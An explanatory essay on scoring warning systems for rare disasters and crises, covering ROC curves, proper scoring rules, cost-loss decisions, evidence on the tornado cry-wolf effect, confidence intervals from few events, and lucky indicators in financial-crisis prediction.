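All the scores so far apply to a system at one threshold. Many indicators are numbers, so the authorities could set the threshold anywhere. A ROC curve (for "relative operating characteristic" or "receiver operating characteristic") plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold. It starts at (0, 0), where the threshold is so high that no warning goes out, and ends at (1, 1), where a warning is always in force. The curve follows the diagonal for a useless indicator and bows toward the top left corner for a good one.

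The area under the curve is 0.5 for a useless indicator and 1 for a perfect one. It equals the probability that the indicator was higher before a randomly chosen disaster than before a randomly chosen quiet period, counting ties as half. *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) notes that the area does not explicitly depend on the base rate. This can mislead, although researchers often treat it as a merit.

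Suppose a system has four alert levels and a record of 10 disasters and 10,000 quiet district-years. The last column shows precision, the machine-learning term for the share of warnings that were correct.

| Warn at | Hits | False alarms | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red only | 5 | 100 | 50% | 1% | 4.8% |
| Orange or above | 8 | 500 | 80% | 5% | 1.6% |
| Yellow or above | 9 | 2,000 | 90% | 20% | 0.4% |
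| Always | 10 | 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 0.1% |

Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of 0.92, which many papers would call excellent. Yet 95% of warnings are false at red, the strictest level, and more than 98% are false at orange. The area is high because the disasters nearly always rank above a typical quiet year, but there are a thousand quiet years for each disaster, and the 1% of them that rank highest produce 100 false alarms against 5 hits. Also, 0.76 of the 0.92 comes from the part of the curve where the false alarm rate is above 20%, where nobody would run a system. If disasters struck one district in ten each year, the same curve would have the same area, and 85% of red warnings would be correct.

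McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that the area under the curve of precision against hit rate, often suggested for rare events, is not generally a better score than the ROC area. It can unduly favor improvements in groups where events are more common, so a multi-country system could raise its score most by improving where disasters are already frequent. It is safer to report the ROC area together with the hit rate and precision at the threshold officials use.

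### Warnings given as probabilities

Some warnings come as a probability, such as a 10% chance of a coup this year. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The logarithmic score is the average negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both scores as defined here.

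Both scores are "strictly proper", meaning that forecasters get the best expected score only by stating the probability they believe. If the true chance is q and the forecaster says p, the expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term doesn't depend on the forecast, and the first is smallest when p equals q. Accuracy isn't strictly proper, because a forecaster who thinks a war has a 30% chance scores the same by saying 30% or 0%.

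The warnings of the 50 districts can be turned into probabilities of 8 in 48 (17%) after a warning and 2 in 952 (0.2%) without one. The table compares these probabilities with those of two forecasters who know nothing about individual districts.

| Forecast | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0% | 0.0100 | infinite |
| Always 1%, the base rate | 0.0099 | 0.056 |
| 17% after a warning, 0.2% otherwise | 0.0087 | 0.036 |

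The three forecasters have nearly the same Brier score, and always forecasting a zero chance of disaster scores only 0.0001 worse than always forecasting the base rate. Stephenson and colleagues point out that for reliable forecasts the Brier score approaches zero as events get rarer, regardless of skill. Dividing by the base-rate forecaster's score makes the differences easier to see, with the warning system improving on the base rate by 12.5% under the Brier score and by 36% under the logarithmic score.

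The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most where probabilities are tiny. Suppose the true chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 a year and a forecaster says 1 in 100,000. The mistake worsens the expected Brier score by about 0.1% and the expected logarithmic score by about 46%, because the Brier score weights all decision thresholds equally while the logarithmic score gives much more weight to those near 0 and 1. People who guard against catastrophes usually act on chances of a few percent or less, so most of the Brier score concerns thresholds they would never use. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) offer a clipped Brier score that covers only a chosen range of thresholds.

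The logarithmic score's sensitivity makes it awkward to use. *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules* (2025) notes that it is infinite if an event happens after a forecast of zero, and one such mistake outweighs any number of good forecasts. A common fix is to score any outcome given a probability below, say, 0.001 as if it had been given 0.001. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast, shows that the score is then no longer proper, which matters because many catastrophes have probabilities below such a floor. A forecaster who believes the chance is 1 in 2,000 does better to say zero, because the loss is the same if the event happens and the score is slightly better if it doesn't.

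Neither score can reliably distinguish an annual probability of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100,000 on a realistic record. If 1 in 1,000 is right, there is still a 90% chance that a century passes without the event, in which case the forecaster who said 1 in 100,000 does better on both scores.

Averaging scores across common and rare events can hide skill at predicting the rare ones. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 50 questions that have a 50% base rate and 50 that have a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly and states the base rate on the other questions has a Brier score of about 0.125. A forecaster who knows nothing about the rare events but does modestly better on the 50% questions gets a lower, and therefore better, score of about 0.1.

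Paleka and colleagues also warn against relying on calibration, which measures whether events given a 10% chance, for example, happen 10% of the time. Someone who gives each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help predict who will be chosen. A forecaster who gives five front-runners, including the eventual pope, 10% each and the rest 0.5% is worse calibrated but much more useful.

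Finally, the Brier and logarithmic scores stay the same if events and non-events swap places, as *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) points out. A forecaster who gives war a 1% chance before war breaks out therefore gets the same penalty as one who gives it a 99% chance before a year of peace, though few governments would consider the two mistakes equal.

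## Weighing a missed catastrophe against false alarms

In Peirce's score, the weight of a miss relative to a false alarm depends only on how rare the event is. A farmer or a health ministry would rather weigh the two mistakes by the harm or expense each causes. Since the 1960s meteorologists have done this with a simple model called the cost-loss rule.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose that acting on a warning costs an amount C whether or not the disaster comes, and that acting prevents a loss of L if it does come. (L now stands for a loss, not for the likelihood ratio.) If the disaster has probability p, not acting costs pL on average and acting costs C. Acting is therefore cheaper whenever pL is greater than C, which means whenever

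p > C / L.

C / L is the cost-loss ratio. If acting prevents only part of the damage, L is that part.

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the rule to Aesop's fable. Six villagers who each lose an hour of work worth $10 lose $60 in total, and a wolf that kills three sheep worth $200 each costs the village $600. The ratio of cost to loss is 0.1, so the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, which means up to nine in ten of his cries could be false. At these prices the villagers were wrong to stop coming after two or three false alarms, at least if the boy was honest.

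The ratio can be far smaller for catastrophes. The system with four alert levels from the previous section faced 10 disasters and 10,000 quiet district-years. Suppose that protecting a district for a year costs $1 million, and that a disaster in an unprotected district costs either $500 million or $5 billion. The last two columns give the combined cost of protection and damage, in millions of dollars.

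| Act on | Warnings | False alarm ratio | Unprotected disasters | Total if a disaster costs $500 million | Total if a disaster costs $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | – | 10 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Red only | 105 | 95% | 5 | 2,605 | 25,105 |
| Orange or above | 508 | 98.4% | 2 | 1,508 | 10,508 |
| Yellow or above | 2,009 | 99.6% | 1 | 2,509 | 7,009 |
| Always | 10,010 | 99.9% | 0 | 10,010 | 10,010 |

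If a disaster costs $500 million, the best policy is to act on orange and red warnings, although more than 98% of them are false. If it costs $5 billion, acting on yellow warnings is also worthwhile, and protecting every district every year is cheaper than acting only on orange and red.

The rule applies to each additional warning, not to the average one. At $500 million the cost-loss ratio is 0.2%. Moving from orange to yellow adds 1,501 warnings, of which only one (0.07%) is correct, so the extra warnings cost more than they save, even though 0.45% of all warnings at yellow or above are correct. An evaluator can judge from the overall false alarm ratio whether the system is worth heeding, but not whether its threshold is in the right place.

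C is easy to underestimate when it is spread over many people. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under county-wide tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, time worth $2.7 billion a year.

### Average losses and very bad months

Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, works out what the rule implies for a system with a known hit rate H and false alarm rate F. The user faces n occasions, such as the days of a month, and the event has base rate s. The expected total loss is

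nsL − ns(L − C)H + n(1 − s)CF.

The first term is the loss if nobody ever acts. The second is the saving from hits, each of which replaces a loss of L with a cost of C. The third is the cost of acting on false alarms. The total is smaller than the loss from never acting if

H / F > (C / (L − C)) × ((1 − s) / s).

This is the cost-loss rule in another form, because the inequality holds exactly when the share of warnings that are correct exceeds C / L.

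Stephenson considers a hazard, such as freezing days, with a base rate of 1 in 30 and a cost-loss ratio of 1/10, which is typical for users of weather warnings. The right-hand side is (1/9) × 29, or 3.2, so a warning has to be at least 3.2 times as likely before a freezing day as before a mild one. The example's forecasts have an odds ratio of 10 at every threshold. This fixes their ROC curve, and the user chooses a point on it.

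The expected loss is lowest at a false alarm rate of 0.08. Stephenson then simulated many months and calculated the 99th percentile of the total loss, the level that only one month in a hundred exceeds. This level, which financial firms call "value at risk", is lowest at a false alarm rate of 0.23. His formulas give the following figures for a 30-day month, counting the loss from one unprotected event as 1.

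| Policy | False alarm rate | Hit rate | Warnings a month | Average loss | Chance of two or more unprotected events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0 | 0% | 0 | 1.00 | 26% |
| Lowest average loss | 0.08 | 47% | 2.8 | 0.81 | 10% |
| Lowest 99th percentile | 0.23 | 75% | 7.4 | 0.99 | 3% |
| Always act | 1 | 100% | 30 | 3.00 | 0% |

A user who chooses a false alarm rate of 0.23 saves almost nothing on average compared with never acting. But accepting the extra false alarms cuts the chance of a very bad month, with two or more unprotected events, from 26% to 3%. Stephenson assumes that events are independent. Real hazards often come in clusters, which generally makes the total loss more variable and strengthens the case for the higher rate.

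Minimizing the average loss is right for many small losses that even out over time, such as those from frost on a road network. But the money a country saves on false alarms over many years can't make up for losing its capital to a flood, so the country is better off reducing the risk of the worst outcomes.

Stephenson reaches a similar conclusion for vanishingly rare events. He assumes that the loss has an upper limit, so the base rate eventually falls below the cost-loss ratio. Forecasters also catch a smaller share of events as the events get more extreme. Under these conditions, warnings reduce the average loss only if they are much rarer than the events themselves, so a system run purely to minimize average loss issues almost no warnings of the most extreme events. This doesn't hold if the loss grows as fast as the event gets rarer. A once-in-a-thousand-years event that costs ten thousand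 times as much as the precaution justifies permanent protection on average loss alone.

The 99th percentile of losses can also miss a rare catastrophe. If a catastrophe has a 0.5% chance of happening during the period, the loss without protection is zero in 99.5% of cases, so the 99th percentile is zero too and never acting looks like the best policy. Planners who want to limit extreme losses therefore need a longer period, a higher percentile or a measure that averages over the worst cases.

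### How central banks weigh the two errors

Economists who study financial crises can rarely estimate the cost of a false alarm, so they ask policymakers how much they mind each kind of error. Many previously relied on the noise-to-signal ratio, which divides the false alarm rate by the hit rate, and considered an indicator useful if this ratio was below 1. That threshold is far too lenient by Stephenson's inequality, which requires a ratio below 0.31 in his example.

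Alessi and Detken (2009), in *'Real Time' Early Warning Indicators for Costly Asset Price Boom/Bust Cycles*, proposed a stricter test at the European Central Bank. They define a policymaker's loss as

θ × (share of crises missed) + (1 − θ) × (false alarm rate),

where θ, between 0 and 1, expresses how much the policymaker minds misses. Someone who ignores the indicator and never reacts has a loss of θ, and someone who always reacts has a loss of 1 − θ. The indicator's "usefulness" is the smaller of these two numbers minus the loss from following the indicator. A negative usefulness means that the policymaker would do better without it.

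At θ = 0.5, the warning system in the invented country of 50 districts, with its hit rate of 80% and false alarm rate of 4%, has a loss of 0.12 and a usefulness of 0.38. A perfect system would have a usefulness of 0.5. Usefulness at this θ is always half of Peirce's score, so it has the same hidden weighting. There are 99 quiet district-years for each disaster, so a policymaker who picks 0.5 to be even-handed is treating one missed disaster as 99 times as bad as one false alarm.

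Sarlin (2013), in *On policymakers' loss function and the evaluation of early warning systems*, removed this effect by bringing in the base rate, so that the preference applies to each individual miss and each individual false alarm. He also divides the usefulness by the highest value any system could reach. If μ is the weight on a miss and 1 − μ the weight on a false alarm, the 50 districts give these results:

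| μ | One miss is as bad as | Share of possible usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 false alarm | −320% |
| 0.80 | 4 false alarms | −20% |
| 0.95 | 19 false alarms | 59% |
| 0.99 | 99 false alarms | 76% |

Because the system raised five false alarms for every hit, its warnings break even for someone who considers a miss five times as bad as a false alarm. They are worse than no warnings for someone who minds both errors equally, and very useful for someone who greatly fears a miss.

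Alessi and Detken replied in *On policymakers' loss functions and the evaluation of early warning systems* (2014) that Sarlin's measure is too sensitive to small changes in the preference and hard to use for policy. The measure is indeed sensitive, since moving μ from 0.95 to 0.99 is equivalent to moving θ from 0.16 to 0.50. But this comes largely from squeezing the preference into a scale from 0 to 1, where a missed crisis 19 times as bad as a false alarm gets almost the same value as one 99 times as bad. Asking policymakers directly how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one missed crisis would solve much of the problem. For rare catastrophes Sarlin's version seems better, because the harm comes from individual crises and individual alarms.

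The preference also determines the threshold when the system produces probabilities. *Optimizing policymakers' loss functions in crisis prediction* (Sarlin and von Schweinitz, 2017) shows that in the long run it is best to signal whenever the probability of a crisis exceeds 1 − μ. A threshold of 20% treats a missed crisis as four times as bad as a false alarm, which is the cost-loss rule with a ratio of 0.2. Most researchers instead pick the threshold that would have given the smallest loss on past crises. Sarlin and von Schweinitz found that such thresholds shift whenever new data arrive and, on average, do worse on data not used to set them.

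### Whose losses count

The people who issue warnings often have different losses from the people who receive them. Alessi and Detken believed in 2009 that most central bankers had a θ below 0.5, meaning they gave more weight to false alarms than to missed booms, though they thought the financial crisis might have raised it. A central bank that misses a boom can still soften the bust with low interest rates and emergency lending, but one that ends a boom because of a false alarm faces public anger for having "spoiled the party".

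Economou, Stephenson and colleagues (2016), in *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings*, showed how much the best warning can depend on whose losses are counted, using forecasts of heavy winter rain in the English county of Devon. They wrote one table of losses for a member of the public and one for a forecaster. Each loses 100 if the heaviest rain arrives without a warning. If a red warning, the highest of four levels, proves unnecessary, the member of the public loses 25 in wasted precautions and the forecaster loses 70 in embarrassment. They calculated which warning gives the smallest expected loss for each of eight levels of forecast rain. A red warning is best for the member of the public at the top three levels but is never best for the forecaster.

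The automatic rule that the UK Met Office used to suggest warnings behaved much like the forecaster's rule, and it gave one red warning in the winter of 2013–2014. This shows that a low false alarm ratio may reflect the interests of the people giving the warnings. It doesn't show that the Met Office was protecting its reputation, because Economou and colleagues made up the loss tables and human forecasters make the final decision at the Met Office. An evaluator should ask users for their losses before judging whether a system warns too often.

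### When people stop listening

So far every warning has led to action. Forecasters worry that after enough false alarms people will ignore the next warning, as the villagers did. Roulston and Smith add this "cry-wolf effect" to the cost-loss rule with a compliance rate q, the probability that people act on a warning. When forecasters warn of an event with probability p, the expected cost becomes

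qC + (1 − q)pL.

If q is fixed, the best threshold is still C / L. Fewer people act, but those who do still gain whenever p is above C / L.

The answer changes if compliance depends on the threshold. In the simplest version q equals the threshold, so 10% of people act if the forecaster warns at 10%. Roulston and Smith also assume that all forecast probabilities are equally common. If acting costs very little, the loss that warnings prevent is then proportional to w(1 − w²), where w is the threshold. Raising w increases the share of people who act but leaves more of the risk unwarned. The prevented loss is largest at w = 1/√3, or about 58%. The Met Office was then using a threshold of 60% for its early warnings of severe weather, far above the cost-loss ratio of most such events.

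This result doesn't carry over well to catastrophes. Roulston and Smith ran a second version in which high probabilities are rare and people vary in how much they resent false alarms. Raising the threshold helped most when events were fairly common, precautions were cheap and people were only slightly intolerant of false alarms. It then cut costs by more than half. With rare events and very intolerant people, the best threshold cut costs by less than 5% compared with the ordinary rule. Such people respond only to near-certain forecasts, which forecasters can almost never make for rare events, so the warnings lose most of their value whatever the threshold. Roulston and Smith admit that the true relation between false alarms and compliance is poorly understood.

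### The evidence from tornado warnings

The United States is a good place to look for a cry-wolf effect, because about three in four tornado warnings there are false alarms and that share varies from place to place. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004, holding other factors constant. Where the local false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher. This evidence for a cry-wolf effect is indirect, because they did not observe whether anyone ignored a warning.

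Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed 804 people by telephone within weeks of 17 tornadoes or warnings between 2008 and 2010 and asked what they had done. Their coefficients imply that where a county's false alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds that a person took any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower.

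But the people interviewed had little idea how often their warnings were false. Nearly two-thirds rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, where 1 meant "never", and these ratings predicted neither the actual false alarm ratio nor what people did. False alarms that people don't notice seem unlikely to make them complacent, so something else about those counties may explain part of the result. Only 11% of the households called took part, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution.

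*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a larger study, found no such effect. It surveyed about 4,000 people in twelve southeastern states in 2016. Neither the county's actual false alarm ratio nor the number of warnings it had received predicted whether people had acted on a tornado warning. The sample was large enough that it should have revealed an effect of the size Trainor and colleagues reported. People again underestimated the ratio, guessing 39% on average when the actual figure in their counties was close to 90%. Those who guessed higher were slightly more likely to have acted. After a false alarm, people mostly reported relief and gratitude, and 58% said it would make them more likely to follow the next warning, though 38% said they would second-guess it.

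The two surveys differ in ways that might explain their conflicting results. Trainor and colleagues asked about a storm that had just passed, while many people in the later survey had to remember an older one. Lim and colleagues also counted milder steps, such as collecting supplies. Earlier work on hurricanes and floods mostly found no cry-wolf effect, but PreventionWeb reports that a University of Washington experiment found that false alarms contribute to people ignoring weather warnings. On balance, the effect probably exists but is smaller than forecasters fear.

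*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) reports a regional survey in which both false alarms and missed tornadoes reduced trust in the National Weather Service. People who trusted the service were more likely to say they would take protective action after a hypothetical warning. A service that raises its warning threshold to protect its credibility may therefore lose some credibility when it misses tornadoes as a result.

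*Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* (Christian Science Monitor, 2017) reported that Weather Service forecasters had raised their threshold for issuing warnings without any change in skill, so they issued fewer false alarms but missed more tornadoes. This helps explain why the service usually meets its goal for false alarms but falls short on detection and lead time. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms had merit. But his 2009 study with Sutter found that false alarms and lead times affect casualties about equally, which suggested that the service could not save lives by trading one kind of error for the other.

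The four alert levels give a rough idea of how strong a cry-wolf effect would have to be to change the choice of threshold. With disasters at $500 million, acting on orange and red saves $3,492 million compared with doing nothing, and acting on red alone saves $2,395 million. If only some districts respond, both savings shrink in proportion. Issuing red warnings alone is therefore better only if it makes districts at least 46% more likely to respond. Red warnings have a false alarm ratio about three percentage points lower than orange and red together. The sheltering estimate of Trainor and colleagues, the strongest effect on behavior in these surveys, implies that a three-point drop would raise the odds of a response by about 17%. That estimate comes from households sheltering from tornadoes, and governments deciding whether to evacuate a district may react much more strongly to false alarms.

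## How much a handful of outcomes can show

The cost-loss rule needs a hit rate and a false alarm rate, and the examples so far treat the recorded values of both as exact. But the recorded hit rate for a rare disaster is based on only a handful of events, so the true rate may be far from it.

### Three hits out of three

Suppose a system has warned of all three disasters it has faced. If its true hit rate is h and each disaster is a fresh test, the chance of three hits is h³. A system that catches only half of all disasters would manage this one time in eight. A 95% confidence interval is, roughly, the range of true hit rates that the record doesn't clearly contradict. Its lower end is the value of h at which three hits in three would have a chance of only 2.5%. Solving h³ = 0.025 gives 29%, so the interval runs from 29% to 100%. The same method works for other counts:

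| Record | Hit rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Three of three | 100% | 29–100% |
| Jamuna readiness alarm, 1987–2019 (2 of 5) | 40% | 5–85% |
| The same with July 2020 added (3 of 6) | 50% | 12–88% |
| Invented country of 50 districts (8 of 10) | 80% | 44–97% |
| Finley's tornadoes (28 of 51) | 55% | 40–69% |

Adding the success of July 2020 barely narrows the Jamuna interval. For the lower end of such an interval to reach 90%, a system would have to warn of about 35 disasters without a miss, which would take about 350 years if disasters came once a decade.

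The false alarm rate is much easier to estimate precisely because there are many quiet periods. The invented country's 40 false alarms in 990 quiet district-years give an interval of about 3% to 5.5%, if each district-year counts as a separate test.

### When nothing has happened

Some records contain no events. If an event has a yearly probability p, the chance of fifty years without one is (1 − p)⁵⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 5.8%. The rule of three gives a quick approximation. After n trials without an event, the upper 95% limit on the probability is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Fifty years without an event are compatible with a yearly rate as high as about 6%, or one event every 17 years. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting no complications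 from new operations, for series of more than 30 patients.

The rule also applies to an unbroken run of successes, so 50 hits in a row are compatible with a miss rate of up to 6%. According to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, a textbook extract, the rule requires independent trials and a constant probability. A country's risk of war is very unlikely to stay constant for fifty years.

Even when the average rate is steady, a few events are consistent with very different rates. In the National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022), the geomagnetism researcher Jeffrey Love remarks that the great magnetic storms of 1859 and 1921 look like once-in-500-years events, although they came 62 years apart. Two storms in the 163 years from 1859 to 2022 are consistent with any average rate between one in 23 years and one in 670. Starting the count in the year of a storm also makes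 storms look more common than they are.

The rule's limits for separate hazards shouldn't be added together. Suppose a government watches ten hazards, and none has struck in fifty years. Adding the ten limits of 6% gives a limit of 60% on the yearly chance of some disaster. But applying the rule to all ten together gives a limit of 6%, because there have been fifty years without any of them. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against using the rule to combine or compare risks, because its pessimism compounds.

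### How far the record should move an opinion

The same three hits can also help compare two possible hit rates for the system. A system with a true hit rate of 90% has a 0.9³ = 0.729 chance of three hits in three, and one with a hit rate of 50% has a 0.5³ = 0.125 chance. The ratio is 5.8, so the record favors a 90% hit rate over 50% by about 6 to 1. This is also a likelihood ratio, but the earlier one compared dangerous years with quiet ones.

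When a system that catches 90% of disasters is compared with one that catches 50%, each hit multiplies the likelihood ratio by 1.8 and each miss divides it by 5. If the system had missed one of the three disasters, the record would have favored the 50% system by about 1.5 to 1. A few outcomes can't distinguish systems with similar hit rates. Three hits favor a 90% system over an 80% one by only 1.4 to 1, and it would take 15 hits in a row to reach 6 to 1. The comparison should also include quiet periods, since a single quiet month without an alarm rules out a system that always sounds one.

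By Bayes' theorem, the odds after seeing the record are the odds before it times the likelihood ratio. Someone who thought the 90% and 50% systems equally likely should now be 85% confident in the better one. Someone who gave it a 10% chance should now give it 39%, and someone who gave it 1% should give it about 6%. All three have read the record correctly. With so few events, the conclusion depends mostly on the prior probability, so people should defend their priors openly. A gauge upstream of a town deserves a higher prior than an index of hostile newspaper articles, because the water has to pass the gauge before it reaches the town.

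It is hard to choose a prior that favors no particular answer. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, treat a prior as a record of imaginary earlier trials. After fifty years without an event, a prior worth one event in two trials gives a 1.9% chance of an event next year, while one worth half an event in one trial gives 1.0%. Statisticians call both priors "noninformative", yet the first estimate is about twice the second. Before any data, both priors also put half their weight on probabilities above 50%, which is implausible for a yearly risk of war.

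They recommend using existing knowledge about the risk. In one of their examples, 167 patients receive a new contrast agent (a substance that makes organs visible on X-rays) without a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the risk, twelve times the known risk of the old agent. A prior centered on the old agent's risk, with 95% of its weight below five times that risk, lowers the limit to 0.11%.

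A cautious assumption about one quantity can be a reckless one about another. In a trial screening program for a disorder that affects one baby in 250,000, Smith's newborn daughter was the first to test positive, after about 13,000 negatives. If the false positive rate were zero, as recorded, she would certainly have been ill. Using the rule of three's upper limit on that rate puts the chance that she was ill at about 2%, and using a prior based on expert knowledge of the test puts it at about 5%. Officials face the same problem when an alarm sounds for the first time. If they cautiously assume the highest plausible false alarm rate, they are less likely to act.

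### One crisis is one observation

These calculations assume that every event is a separate test. Ten districts that flood in the same storm are closer to one test than to ten. If the invented country's 10 disasters came from four storms and its system warned of three, the interval for the hit rate widens from 44–97% to 19–99%.

Monthly data pose the same problem. In the IMF working paper *Autocorrelation-Corrected Standard Errors in Panel Probits*, Berg and Coke (2004) examined a model that uses five economic indicators to estimate each month the chance of a currency crisis within the next 24 months. The data cover 5,025 country-months from 23 countries, and a crisis followed within 24 months in 813 of them. But those 813 country-months make only about 34 windows of 24 months. If a crisis is 22 months away now, it will be 21 months away next month, and an overvalued currency will probably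 still be overvalued, so a model that is wrong in one month is likely to be wrong in the next.

Berg and Coke generated artificial data with the same persistence to see how much the estimates actually varied. The usual method understated the standard errors (the typical size of the random error in an estimate) by up to a factor of four. Random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so for the most persistent indicators, 5,025 months of data were equivalent to only about 300 independent months. For four of the five indicators, a test that should reject the true value in 5% of runs rejected it in 57% to 65%.

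They corrected the standard errors in two ways. One keeps the model's estimates but recalculates their uncertainty, adding the products of errors up to 30 months apart to the usual sum of squared errors. Errors that persist then raise the uncertainty instead of being counted as independent evidence. The other, a bootstrap, draws 23 countries at random from the sample, allowing repeats and keeping each country's whole history together, and re-estimates the model. It repeats this about 500 times and measures how much the estimates vary. The two methods broadly agreed. The table gives each indicator's t-statistic, which is the estimate divided by its standard error, before and after the first correction. Values above about 2 are conventionally significant.

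| Indicator | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Overvalued exchange rate | 13.5 | 3.3 |
| Current account balance | 9.5 | 3.0 |
| Loss of reserves | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Export growth | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| Money supply relative to reserves | 2.8 | 0.7 |

Three of the five indicators remain statistically significant, so the model had some real predictive power, though the evidence for it is much weaker than it seemed. Berg had made the mistake in an earlier paper, and Berg and Coke list several other papers that appear to share it. The first correction also needs a lot of data. With about 1,500 observations, the corrected standard errors were still up to 30% too small. Neither method fully accounts for a panic that spreads between countries, because both treat the countries as independent.

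### Pooling countries and hazards

Researchers usually get more events by pooling countries. Fuertes and Kalotychou (2005), in *The Role of Heterogeneity in Early Warning Systems for Sovereign Debt Crises*, counted 175 defaults in 96 developing countries between 1984 and 2002, fewer than two per country. A model with a separate baseline risk for each country could use only 53 of the countries, because the default status of the others never changed during the sample.

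Pooling assumes that the same warning signs mean the same thing in every country. Fuertes and Kalotychou's tests firmly rejected that assumption. Yet when they forecast five years of data not used to fit the models, the simple pooled model was among the most accurate, while the models tailored to each country mostly did worse than naive benchmarks. This is most likely because learning a country's own pattern from one or two defaults adds more error than wrongly assuming that countries are alike. As a compromise, van den Berg, Candelon and Urbain (2008) suggest in *A cautious Note on the Use of Panel Models* that countries be sorted into similar groups first. That makes sense in principle, but grouping by region brought Fuertes and Kalotychou little or no gain.

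An evaluator can pool records from other systems at partial weight. Suppose one country's system has caught three of three disasters, and similar systems abroad have caught 60 of 100. Pooling everything gives 63 of 103, or 61%. An evaluator who thinks the foreign record is only partly relevant could count it as 6 of 10, which gives 9 of 13, or 69%. The foreign record then acts as a prior, and its weight reflects how similar the evaluator believes the systems to be.

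Pooling different kinds of hazard is harder to justify. If an agency has foreseen 18 of 20 floods and one of five coups, its combined hit rate of 76% describes neither record. Coup plotters hide their plans, so success with floods is little evidence that the agency's indicators of coups work. It may still be evidence about steps the two share, such as getting warnings to the right minister in time.

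### Lucky indicators

Having few events also makes it easy to find indicators that fit them by chance. Suppose an indicator has nothing to do with five past crises and is in alarm half the time. It still has a 1 in 32 chance of being in alarm before all five. Among 60 such indicators, about two would have a perfect record. Demanding fewer alarms helps, but accepting one miss gives luck more room:

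| Share of time in alarm | Chance of catching at least 4 of 5 | Expected among 60 useless indicators | Expected among 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19% | 11 | 113 |
| 30% | 3.1% | 1.8 | 18 |
| 20% | 0.7% | 0.4 | 4 |
| 10% | 0.05% | 0.03 | 0.3 |

Sixty candidate indicators is a realistic number. Rose and Spiegel (2009), in *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis*, tested more than sixty possible causes of the crisis and found no link between most of the commonly cited ones and which countries it hit. Six hundred is also plausible, because researchers often test each series as a level, a growth rate and a deviation from trend, each at several lags.

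Choosing the threshold after the fact makes a high score by luck even more likely. If an analyst picks whichever threshold gives the best Peirce score, a useless indicator has a 5.6% chance of scoring 0.5 or more on five independent events, and 0.5 is about what Finley's tornado forecasts scored. Among sixty useless indicators, about three would score that high on average.

The simplest safeguard is to divide the usual 5% standard by the number of indicators tried. With 60 indicators and five events, an indicator that caught all five would pass only if it was in alarm less than 24% of the time, and one that caught four only if it was in alarm less than about 12% of the time. Because the standard depends on how many indicators were tried, analysts should report all of them, including the failures.

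A more exact safeguard is to repeat the whole search on data with no real signal. El-Shagi, Knedlik and von Schweinitz (2013), in *Predicting financial crises*, created 10,000 artificial histories for each type of crisis, chose the thresholds again in each, and recorded how useful the indicators appeared. To preserve the clustering of real currency crises, they shuffled crisis dates in 12-month blocks that covered all countries at once.

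The test showed that similar scores can mean very different things. For the debt crises of 2010 and 2011, which struck five of 11 euro countries, a country's foreign assets scored 0.18 for usefulness out of a possible 0.5. But 97% of the artificial histories did at least as well, because the indicator reflected lasting differences between countries rather than changes before the crises. For currency crises, with 112 events in 20 countries, the real exchange rate scored only 0.14, but almost no artificial history matched it.

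## Testing financial indicators on crises they were not built from

An analyst who tries sixty indicators on five crises will probably find some that fit by luck. The cleanest check is an out-of-sample test, which scores an indicator on events that nobody used to choose it or to set its threshold. Economists could run such tests on the financial crises in Mexico in 1994, East Asia in 1997 and rich countries in 2007 and 2008, because each came after they had built models on earlier crises.

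### The signals approach

Much of this work follows the pattern set by *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, 1998), which examines 15 monthly indicators, such as exports, bank deposits and share prices, one at a time. An indicator signals in any month when it crosses its threshold, and the signal is correct if a currency crisis begins within 24 months. A crisis is a month when a weighted average of the currency's fall and the central bank's loss of foreign reserves is more than three standard deviations above its mean.

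The thresholds are percentiles of each country's own history. With a threshold of 80 for credit growth, a country gets a signal whenever its credit growth is in the highest fifth of its own record. The same percentile therefore corresponds to different growth rates in different countries.

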